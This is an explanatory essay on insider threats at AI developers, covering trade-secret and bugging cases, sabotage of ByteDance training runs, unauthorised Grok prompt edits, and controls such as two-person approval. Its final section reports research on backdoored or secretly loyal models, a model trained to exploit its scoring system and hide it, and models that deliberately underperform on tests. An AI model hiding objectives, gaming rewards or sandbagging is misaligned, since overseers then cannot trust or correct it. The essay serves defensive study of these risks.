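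Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, answered that the government was asking the jury to guess. He said Ding had not used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one count of each for every category of secret.

Ding's lawyers then asked Judge Vince Chhabria to overturn the verdict. A federal judge can do this if no rational jury could have found every element of the offence proved beyond a reasonable doubt. The lawyers also claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. At a hearing in May, Chhabria said he was "somewhat skeptical" about part of the conviction. In June he rejected the claim about jurors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

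His doubts were about timing. To commit economic espionage, a thief must have the state's benefit in mind when stealing the secret. The government had told the jury that Ding stole the files by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023. Its evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state mostly dated from September 2023 or later. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intention from the later conduct.

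Prosecutors argued that Ding could have conceived the whole plan in May 2022, when he began copying, and carried it out over the next 18 months. They said the jury could infer this from his later behavior. Chhabria found the inference too weak, and other explanations also fit the dates. Ding might have started by collecting material to help him get a better job, then decided to found a company, and only later seen the state as a promising customer.

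They also pointed to the December 2023 download. Ding had applied to the talent plan by then, so if the download was itself a theft, he would have had the intention when he committed it. Chhabria replied that Ding had completed the crime with the uploads and that the government had never asked the jury to treat the download as a separate theft. A prosecutor called the two acts "different means of committing the same crime". Fondo said the government could have solved the problem at trial with a few sentences but could not do so afterwards.

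On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found that the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

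MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as also finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he planned to give officials the secrets. Even the evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without sufficient evidence for one element of the crime.

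The jurors and an experienced judge heard the same witnesses and saw the same documents. The jurors unanimously found that Ding had intended to benefit a foreign state, but the judge thought no rational jury could be sure of it. An employer deciding whether an engineer is a spy or an opportunist will usually have much less evidence.

Ding's acquittal depended partly on a demanding standard of proof and partly on how prosecutors had presented the case, so it does not establish that he never thought of helping China. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), a comment on the ruling, notes that timing and even a defendant's "ineptitude" can undermine proof of intent. A thief who steals first and looks for a state customer later is therefore harder to convict of espionage than one who arranges the customer in advance, although the state could obtain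 the same secrets from either.

For the same reason, a company should treat unauthorised copying as serious even before it has evidence of the copier's purpose. Once Ding had finished uploading the files, they were in an account outside Google's control, and what happened to them next depended on plans he made later.

### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint reports the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports it as $2,500. Each theft count alone carried up to ten years in prison.

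Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that his career in technology was over and that he might have to leave the country. They also argued that the publicity would be enough to deter others. Chhabria disagreed. He said Ding had made a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", and he found a sentence without prison hard to accept because of the need to deter others.

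It is doubtful that a year in prison deters such thefts. Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could build what he was offering, and someone who expects to found a valuable company may accept some risk of prison. The chance of being caught probably matters more. Ding copied files for almost a year without being stopped, and he might have gone undetected for longer if he had avoided public presentations.

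Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions don't require a jury verdict, so the government could act against the business two months after failing to prove espionage. It is unclear how much the sanctions will achieve, because Ding's lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct.

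### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer from Saudi Arabia, had put it there two days earlier. He had worked at the company since July 2025. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but footage from elsewhere in the offices placed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there. It also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

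After finding the recorder, OpenAI added a camera to the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. Days before the arrest, staff opened an unattended bag in another room and allegedly found Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. If the FBI's account is accurate, the footage and the bag connect him to the device much more firmly than his visits to the area do.

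OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and where it came from, "identifying that a specific employee had planted it a few days earlier". This claim rests on the word of a company that sells those models and benefits from the story. OpenAI has published no account that would let an outsider separate the models' contribution from that of the cameras and the security staff. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

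Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he was working for anyone to convict him. Attorney General Todd Blanche nevertheless called the case an attempt "to steal sensitive communications" and a serious threat to national security. FBI director Kash Patel said the recorder was there to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The main dispute since then has been whether the recordings were meant for a foreign government, although that is not part of the charge.

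### The dispute over his purpose

On 18 October, prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. They said he had often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. He allegedly agreed but said he would wait until his OpenAI shares vested. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year and had received $2.2 million in equity. Prosecutors also described photographs of equipment in other meeting rooms, internal searches about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, and notes suggesting he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company.

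His travel plans looked suspicious too. Alfozan, his wife and their baby son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest. His wife and son left on 10 October instead, on tickets bought by a relative, a Saudi naval officer.

The defence had an ordinary explanation for most of this. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers said he was about to start parental leave and had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. His wife had to leave by 12 October because her US work permission had ended, and she had since obtained permission to return. Electronic devices that investigators found in the family's home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

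Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full bond, which troubled him because a defendant who loses nothing by fleeing has little reason to stay. The offer also looked like evidence of unusual official interest in Alfozan, though consulates do help citizens in trouble abroad. Because the offer came after the arrest, it cannot show what he had intended in September.

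The defence argued in a filing on 20 November that Alfozan had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. Earlier that month, Judge Chhabria, who had tried Ding, questioned keeping Alfozan in custody unless the government could disclose evidence of a more serious crime.

The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) describes a 23 November filing that contains prosecutors' most detailed allegations. They said the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. Prosecutors said his phone held a photograph of a confidential document that appeared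 to set out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. They also said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government during the same period.

A person who labels and transcribes recordings probably wants to use them, so an accident or a forgotten device is an unlikely explanation for the recordings described in the filing. The filing also suggests more than one recorder or recording place, because the device from the conference room had allegedly been there for only two days and the recordings ran through September. But it does not establish who was supposed to receive the recordings. Someone recording executives for a foreign government, a competitor or personal advantage could organise the files in the same way.

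At a hearing the next day, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS monitor, observe a curfew and stay in the court's district. Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

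The Times of Israel also reports that prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and "trade-secret material" on Alfozan's computer. Trade-secret law makes these statements easier to reconcile. Having a company's secret on a personal computer may break the company's rules, but a theft conviction would also require proof that Alfozan took the secret without permission, for the economic benefit of someone other than the company and to the company's harm.

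In the bail ruling, Tse decided only that Alfozan could safely await trial outside jail, and did not clear him. Investigators were still working on the case at the time. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Traces of the act, doubts about the purpose

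Investigators in both cases could obtain search warrants, seize computers and read private messages, and they knew whom to investigate. In Ding's case they also had two years between the indictment and the trial. They could reconstruct Ding's uploads to the day, and they say they can show that Alfozan was behind the television. By late November 2026, they had not proved in either case that the engineer was acting for a foreign state.

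Contacts abroad are weak evidence because innocent people have them too. They should raise an investigator's suspicion only to the extent that spies are more likely to have them than people who are not spies. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of engineers who spy for their home government exchange messages with its officials, and that 45% of equally well-connected engineers who do not spy do so too. Finding such messages would then double the odds that an engineer is a spy, from, say, one to a thousand to two to a thousand.

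A secret recorder is strong evidence of wrongdoing, because few innocent employees hide one in an executive conference room. But it is evidence of every kind of wrongdoing, including kinds that involve no government. The messages would then have to distinguish a foreign agent from a private opportunist, and a well-paid engineer whom a Saudi AI project wants to recruit might receive them in either case. Talent plans pose a similar problem, since either a spy or a founder seeking public money might have written an application like Ding's.

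Both men were foreign nationals with permanent residence in the United States, but two prosecutions cannot show whether nationality predicts betrayal, or therefore whether screening for foreign ties would help. That would require knowing how many foreign employees are honest and how many American thieves have not been caught.

The useful evidence in both cases concerned conduct. Ding hid two outside jobs, moved company files to a private account and had someone else use his badge. Alfozan allegedly visited a room he had no authority to use and returned to a device that OpenAI had already found. An employer can forbid, look for and respond to each of these acts without first deciding whom the employee serves. OpenAI, for example, added a camera to identify whoever came back for the recorder, regardless of motive.

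This approach has limits too. OpenAI added the camera only after someone had allegedly been recording meetings for weeks, and Google locked Ding out months after the files had left its network. Better monitoring could shorten such delays, but it would also collect more information about honest employees, some of whom would look suspicious for innocent reasons. Preventing the act is more reliable where practical. A lock on the conference room would have kept out an unauthorised visitor without anyone needing to know why the visitor was there.

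## Tampering with a model: ByteDance, xAI and controls on acting alone

Unlike Ding, who copied Google's files without altering them, a person who tampers with a model secretly changes files that stay inside the company. Data-loss-prevention software will not catch this, and colleagues may mistake the damage for an ordinary bug.

Two companies have said publicly that someone tampered with their models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting a research team's training runs in 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, in February and May 2025 on unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt.

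### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, who joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021, had an academic record that few recruiters would have rejected. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the case, he was first author of two papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, while an undergraduate. By 2024 he was a master's student at Peking University.

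ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. The public heard about it only in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had planted a virus in the company's AI training system. According to the rumours, the virus affected 8,000 processors and caused at least $10 million in damage.

ByteDance confirmed the dismissal and called those figures "seriously exaggerated". Its statement, which Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes in English, said that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project but had not affected commercial projects, online services or ByteDance's large models. Some news coverage repeated the disputed claims despite the denial. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the denial under a headline that gave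 the $10 million as fact. A month later, The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) still described the target as the company's large language model infrastructure.

ByteDance said in a notice of 5 November that Tian had tampered with code in June and July, reportedly because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The company then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China. TechNode reports that Tian's repeated denials prompted the suit, and that legal experts thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. A company insider told Yicai that Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police that he was being defamed.

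The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for an apology, 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reports in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). According to the report, he also forfeited his internship pay. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as three years of that pay plus some legal costs, so the forfeited pay may be part of the sum. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

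Meanwhile, Tian's career flourished. In December 2024, he won a best paper award at NeurIPS as first author of a paper on image generation, written with colleagues from ByteDance and Peking University. The conference's reviewers were judging the research and had no reason to ask how Tian treated his colleagues' experiments. By October 2026, investors had put about $30 million into his new AI laboratory. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that the laboratory had ten people and no product, and that the investment valued it at $200 million.

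### Two accounts of the same summer

On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with a colleague's programs but objected to the word "poisoning". 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him as saying that he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze the colleague's tasks, and that he ran it manually about five times in roughly ten days.

Tian said his target was a newer intern who had been taking over other people's computing resources and shutting down their programs. Colleagues had complained to the team leader, but nothing had changed. Tian called his response a "simple" kind of justice and admitted that it was also meeting violence with violence. He denied ever having been short of processors himself.

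Former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them signed. 凤凰网科技 checked the three signatories' online profiles and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on Goku, the project that suffered most according to the document. This makes the document credible as a firsthand account, though it also came from the people who were harmed.

They say the interference lasted four months. It first affected LlamaGen, an intern-led project with at most 100 processors, then Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance launched in April 2024 and gave far more resources. From May to July, Goku's training runs kept going wrong. A large run divides the work among many machines and regularly combines their results, so a fault on a few of them can spoil the whole run and be hard to trace. The team searched logs, repeated jobs and moved them to other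 machines, unsure whether the problem was in the hardware, data, settings or code. According to the document, Tian attended some meetings about the problem.

On 30 July, a team member happened to notice strange edits to the code that feeds data into training on one machine. According to login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, the team found files in Tian's personal directory that seemed designed to disrupt training. Some affected how the machines sampled data, and others affected how they handled gradients, the calculated corrections by which a model learns.

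The two sides disagree about almost everything that would show why Tian did it. If the document describes the files accurately, they fit his account poorly. Someone who only wants to free up processors has to stop a job, and gains nothing by corrupting its data or gradients while it keeps running. But ByteDance has not published the files or the logs, and news reports of the judgment do not say how long the court thought the tampering had lasted. Tian admits he interfered, so outsiders can be confident of that, but not of how much he interfered or why.

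The document also alleges that Tian deceived colleagues about his own project. When he let them try the image model he was supposedly training, it says, he had substituted PixArt, an existing open-source model, and his software secretly added the word "City" to every request so that nobody would notice matching pictures. He had not responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published its report, and nobody has independently confirmed them. Still, people who test a model through a chat window or an image generator usually trust that they are using the right one.

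### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction after users complained.

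By his account, the employee meant well, but one person had still been able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public about the company's owner.

The second change was more conspicuous. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one had circumvented the review.

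xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where anyone could read and comment on each change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch for problems around the clock.

Outsiders could confirm a good deal about Grok's behaviour, since its replies were public and in February users had seen the offending instruction. They could not check the rest of xAI's account. The company's statement on the May incident did not name the person responsible, explain how they had avoided review or say what had happened to them. Some people suspected that xAI's leadership had ordered the change, since Musk had made similar claims about South Africa. No public evidence supports that suspicion, but the only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement.

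Publishing the prompts protects well against secret edits to them but does little about changes elsewhere in the system. Readers can see the text on GitHub but cannot be sure that the deployed model receives exactly that text and nothing else. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI attributed this to an update in code upstream of the chatbot, which had brought outdated instructions back into use for about 16 hours. It did not blame a rogue employee that time.

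### Five controls on acting alone

Security engineers have several ways to make it harder for one person to do serious damage. Each would have helped with some of these incidents but not others.

**Least access** means giving people only the permissions that their present job needs, and withdrawing them when the job changes. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a criminal case in Beijing involving an engineer, Wang, whose department had moved its work to new servers in the summer of 2024. The company told staff three times that the department would lose its right to use the old servers, but nobody disabled Wang's login. On 3 September he logged in to them, set the files of the company's AI games department to delete, and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later, after it had destroyed 89 terabytes.

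Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. Investigators needed his messages to judge his intent, but an administrator could have prevented the loss by closing an account that should already have been closed.

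Giving people only the access they need would have helped less at ByteDance if Tian needed to log in to shared machines for his research. The team could still have let him run his own jobs there without letting him alter other people's. By his account, the intern he was fighting had administrator rights and used them to stop colleagues' programs, so the team may have given more than one person too much access.

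**Few copies of the weights** means keeping a model on a few closely guarded systems. Every extra copy brings more machines to secure and more administrators who can reach it. Limiting copies protects mainly against theft. To detect tampering, a company also wants a protected reference copy to compare with the model in use.

**Logs that nobody can alter** preserve evidence of who did what. A common method adds to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who edits an old entry must also recalculate every later code. An administrator with full control could do that, so a copy of the latest code should be kept on a separate system run by other people. The login records at ByteDance reportedly narrowed the search to two people within a day. They would have been useless if Tian had been able to erase his logins or if the whole team had shared one account. But the records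 did not raise an alarm, and the team checked them only after months of failed runs.

**Review of changes** means that a second person reads new code or instructions before they take effect. It works only if every change has to go through it. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it and changed the live prompt. At ByteDance, the altered code was reportedly on an individual machine, in copies of standard software that a team would be unlikely to review. A company can guard against this by having each machine check before every run that its software matches an approved version, and block the run if it doesn't.

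**Two-person control** goes further than review because the system blocks an action until a second person approves it. Companies can apply it to copying weights, changing a deployed model's instructions, deleting logs or granting permissions. It matters most for granting permissions, because a person who can do that alone can also give themselves a second approver's account.

### What a second approver is worth

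Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in a thousand is malicious. Nobody knows the real share. If two people must approve an action and their honesty is independent, the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both malicious is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

That number slightly overstates the protection, because a company needs to know the risk once a malicious employee has made a request. The chance that the second person is also malicious is then one in a thousand. This is still excellent protection, but it depends on honest approvers catching every bad request.

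Let p be the chance that the person making a request is malicious, q the chance that the approver is malicious too if the requester is, and c the chance that an honest approver waves through a harmful request without noticing. Assuming that malicious requesters ask for something harmful, the chance that a request is harmful and succeeds is

p × [q + (1 − q) × c].

The results change quickly once c or q rises.

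| Situation | Chance that a malicious employee's request succeeds | Chance that a random employee is malicious and succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No second approver | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent approver who never misses anything | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Independent approver who misses 1% of harmful requests | 1.1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| Independent approver who misses 10% | 10.1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
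| Independent approver who misses half | 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Careful approver who shares the motive in one case in five | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |

If an approver misses one harmful request in ten, the control is a hundred times weaker than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. That error rate is plausible for someone who handles dozens of routine requests a day from colleagues they like. A skilled saboteur will also make the request look like an ordinary experiment.

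The bottom row of the table drops the assumption of independence, since malicious employees may be connected. Two friends can share a grievance against a manager, a criminal group can bribe two people, and a government can pressure several of its citizens in the same office. If such links mean that a malicious employee's approver is also malicious one time in five, the success rate is still 20% even when every honest approver is perfectly diligent.

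A malicious employee who can choose the approver will go to the most careless colleague, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the risk. If refusals have no consequences, the employee can also keep asking. With ten approvers who each miss 10% of harmful requests, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company can prevent this with little effort by having the system assign approvers at random, preferably from another team, and record every refusal where the next approver will see it.

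A company can also test its approvers by submitting harmless fake requests that they ought to refuse. This gives an estimate of c, the only number in the formula that the company can measure, because measuring p or q would require knowing who is malicious.

### RAND's security levels

How much of this a company needs depends on whom it is trying to stop. Most people in the field use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

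| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
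| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 is the first level on the scale that explicitly includes insiders. They remain a threat at higher levels because a state agency can recruit, bribe or blackmail an employee, or have its own candidate apply for a job. RAND's list of attacks includes these methods. A company at SL4 or SL5 therefore has to withstand an insider who has professional training and a government's help.

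Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and setting up an insider threat programme. They also recommend confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights even while a model is running, so that an administrator of the machine can't simply read them. For SL5, they envisage isolated networks and specialised hardware. They thought companies could not yet reach that level and would need help from national security agencies.

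The scale rates how well a company protects its model weights from theft. A company could score well and still let one engineer rewrite a chatbot's instructions alone, so neither the ByteDance case nor the xAI case would lower its rating.

No public inspection has placed the leading companies on the scale, so the available figures are estimates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, put its fictional leading American developer at SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3. Kokotajlo and his colleagues follow the industry closely, but they were guessing about the near future. Anthropic gave firmer evidence in February 2026, when it admitted that its security standard left out sophisticated insiders. At least one leading developer, then, was not claiming at that time to have the full protection against insiders that a strict reading of SL3 would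 require.

### Anthropic and the sophisticated insider

That standard dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company adopted the new protections as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It could no longer rule out that the model would help people with some technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

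The ASL-3 announcement described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The limit slows theft because the weights are so large. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives security staff much longer to notice. These speeds are illustrative, as Anthropic did not publish its real limits. The limit would not stop an employee who can remove a disk or who has the authority to raise the limit.

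Both controls make an insider's work harder. But just over a week before the release, Anthropic had changed its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for weakening the standard shortly before it had to meet it. He read the new wording as exempting Anthropic from protecting against any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and guessed that these employees could be a substantial share of the staff.

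Anthropic presented ASL-3 as protection mainly against non-state attackers and left the most capable attackers, above all states, to a higher standard. Some insiders could reasonably be left to that higher standard too. An engineer who maintains the servers that run a model knows where the alarms are and has a legitimate reason to access almost every part of the system. Stopping that engineer may require hardware and procedures that take years to build, and a company that promised such protection too early would be unable to deliver it.

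This argument doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection, which is about the timing. A standard restrains a company only if the company can't relax it whenever it becomes inconvenient. The change was at least public, so critics could find it, and an honest exclusion is more useful to outsiders than a vague claim to cover everybody. But it left open the route a patient attacker would probably choose, which is to recruit an employee. Recruiting becomes comparatively attractive once the standard keeps out most criminals who try to break in.

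In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that also dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards fell short. The new version relies on regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. One goal is to keep central records of all essential development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic says these public goals are not hard commitments.

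Such records could have considerably shortened the search at ByteDance. With every login and file change recorded, investigators might have linked a failed training run to an unexplained login on one of its machines within hours. But the system would also monitor every honest researcher all day, and somebody would have to control it. If the person who runs the monitoring can edit its records alone, the company has mostly shifted the risk of undetected tampering from its researchers to that person.

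### The cost to research

Researchers understandably dislike these controls. They try things quickly, most of which fail, and waiting for permission to try the next one is frustrating. The checks also take time. Suppose 500 researchers each make five changes a day and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each change. The checks would take about 417 hours a day, or roughly a tenth of everyone's working time, not counting the time spent waiting. If only one change in a hundred is sensitive enough to need a second person, the checks would take about four hours a day in total.

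Requiring a second person's approval for one action in a hundred is therefore practical, provided that the company chooses the right actions. Copying weights, editing a live system prompt and granting administrator rights are obvious candidates and fairly rare. Small experiments are too frequent for this, although tampering with one can waste weeks of work. For these experiments, automatic checks that the software is unaltered would take up much less of researchers' time than human approval.

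Heavy controls also make reviews less careful. If people must approve too many actions, they stop reading the requests, and c in the formula rises. A company that doubles the number of actions needing approval could end up with less protection for the few that matter.

Sabotage slows research too. Tian's former colleagues describe three months of debugging on a project that ByteDance considered strategically important. Review and good records would also have caught honest mistakes, which are surely far more common than malicious acts and can look the same in a failing run. A developer would probably want many of these controls even if none of its employees were malicious. Protection against a trained spy is harder to justify commercially, because the company pays for all of it while much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

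Approval rules need an exception for emergencies. If a chatbot starts producing dangerous answers in the middle of the night, an engineer should be able to switch it off without waking a second person. The system can allow this while still preventing the same engineer from rewriting the chatbot's instructions alone. If a lone change is unavoidable, the system should alert someone else immediately and reverse the change unless a colleague approves it by morning. xAI dated its unauthorised edit to 3:15 a.m., when few reviewers would have been awake.

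## Looking for a hidden backdoor or loyalty in a finished model

Approval rules and good records make tampering harder but may not prevent all of it. A company can also examine the finished model, and so can a customer who had no part in making it. If this examination reliably revealed tampering, nobody would have to judge the developer's intentions or trust the developer's account of the training.

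Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage that makes a model perform worse is fairly easy to detect because the model's test scores fall, although ByteDance's researchers reportedly spent months on failing runs before they suspected a person. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger its maker chose. A secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, may be harder still. In its most worrying form, the model would work out how to help that person or group in all kinds of situations, with no fixed trigger for a tester to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think current models can't do this but may be able to soon.

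### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A bank might pay an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's decisions on old applications. But the firm may have built in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, such as a different last digit in the amount, always gets the loan approved. The firm could then sell that trick to applicants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), and prove that in some cases the bank could not detect the backdoor.

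Their results depend on what the tester can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the proof covers every classifier (any model that sorts inputs into categories). A dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version of the classifier, and no efficient test will find an input on which it disagrees with the original. If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: networks with a single hidden layer, and models that use a technique called random Fourier features. For these, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honest one.

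An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. The proofs assume that no efficient test can solve certain mathematical problems. Nobody has proved this assumption, but cryptographers rely on similar ones to protect everyday communications.

The theorem shows that no test that relies only on a model's answers can certify that an arbitrary classifier is free of backdoors. It implies little directly about today's language models. They are far more complicated than the two kinds of model in the second proof, so the theorem does not establish that a tester who has their weights must fail. It also does not show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are equally well hidden.

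Goldwasser and colleagues also considered disabling a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because some of their backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor relies on. A trainer who expects the noise can also prepare for it.

The later paper *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for defenders when attackers can influence a model only through labelled examples in its training data. The model has to learn the trigger condition from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and equally many examples can learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot plant a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, and in every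 set-up the defender could reconstruct any backdoor that worked.

This helps less than it seems to, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and so must already have caught it in action or found it some other way. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who alter the weights directly or control the randomness in training. An engineer on the training team might be able to do these things, whereas someone who puts poisoned pages on the web can't.

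### Auditing games

An early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), planted a backdoor in language models. The models were helpful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023, but could insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected such models with simple measurements of their internal activity. But Lamerton and Roger (2026) point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that it is unknown whether this would work on a model trained to evade detection.

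In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants something in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the hidden objective. It also cites a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, whose models deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Questioning those models was not enough to identify them.

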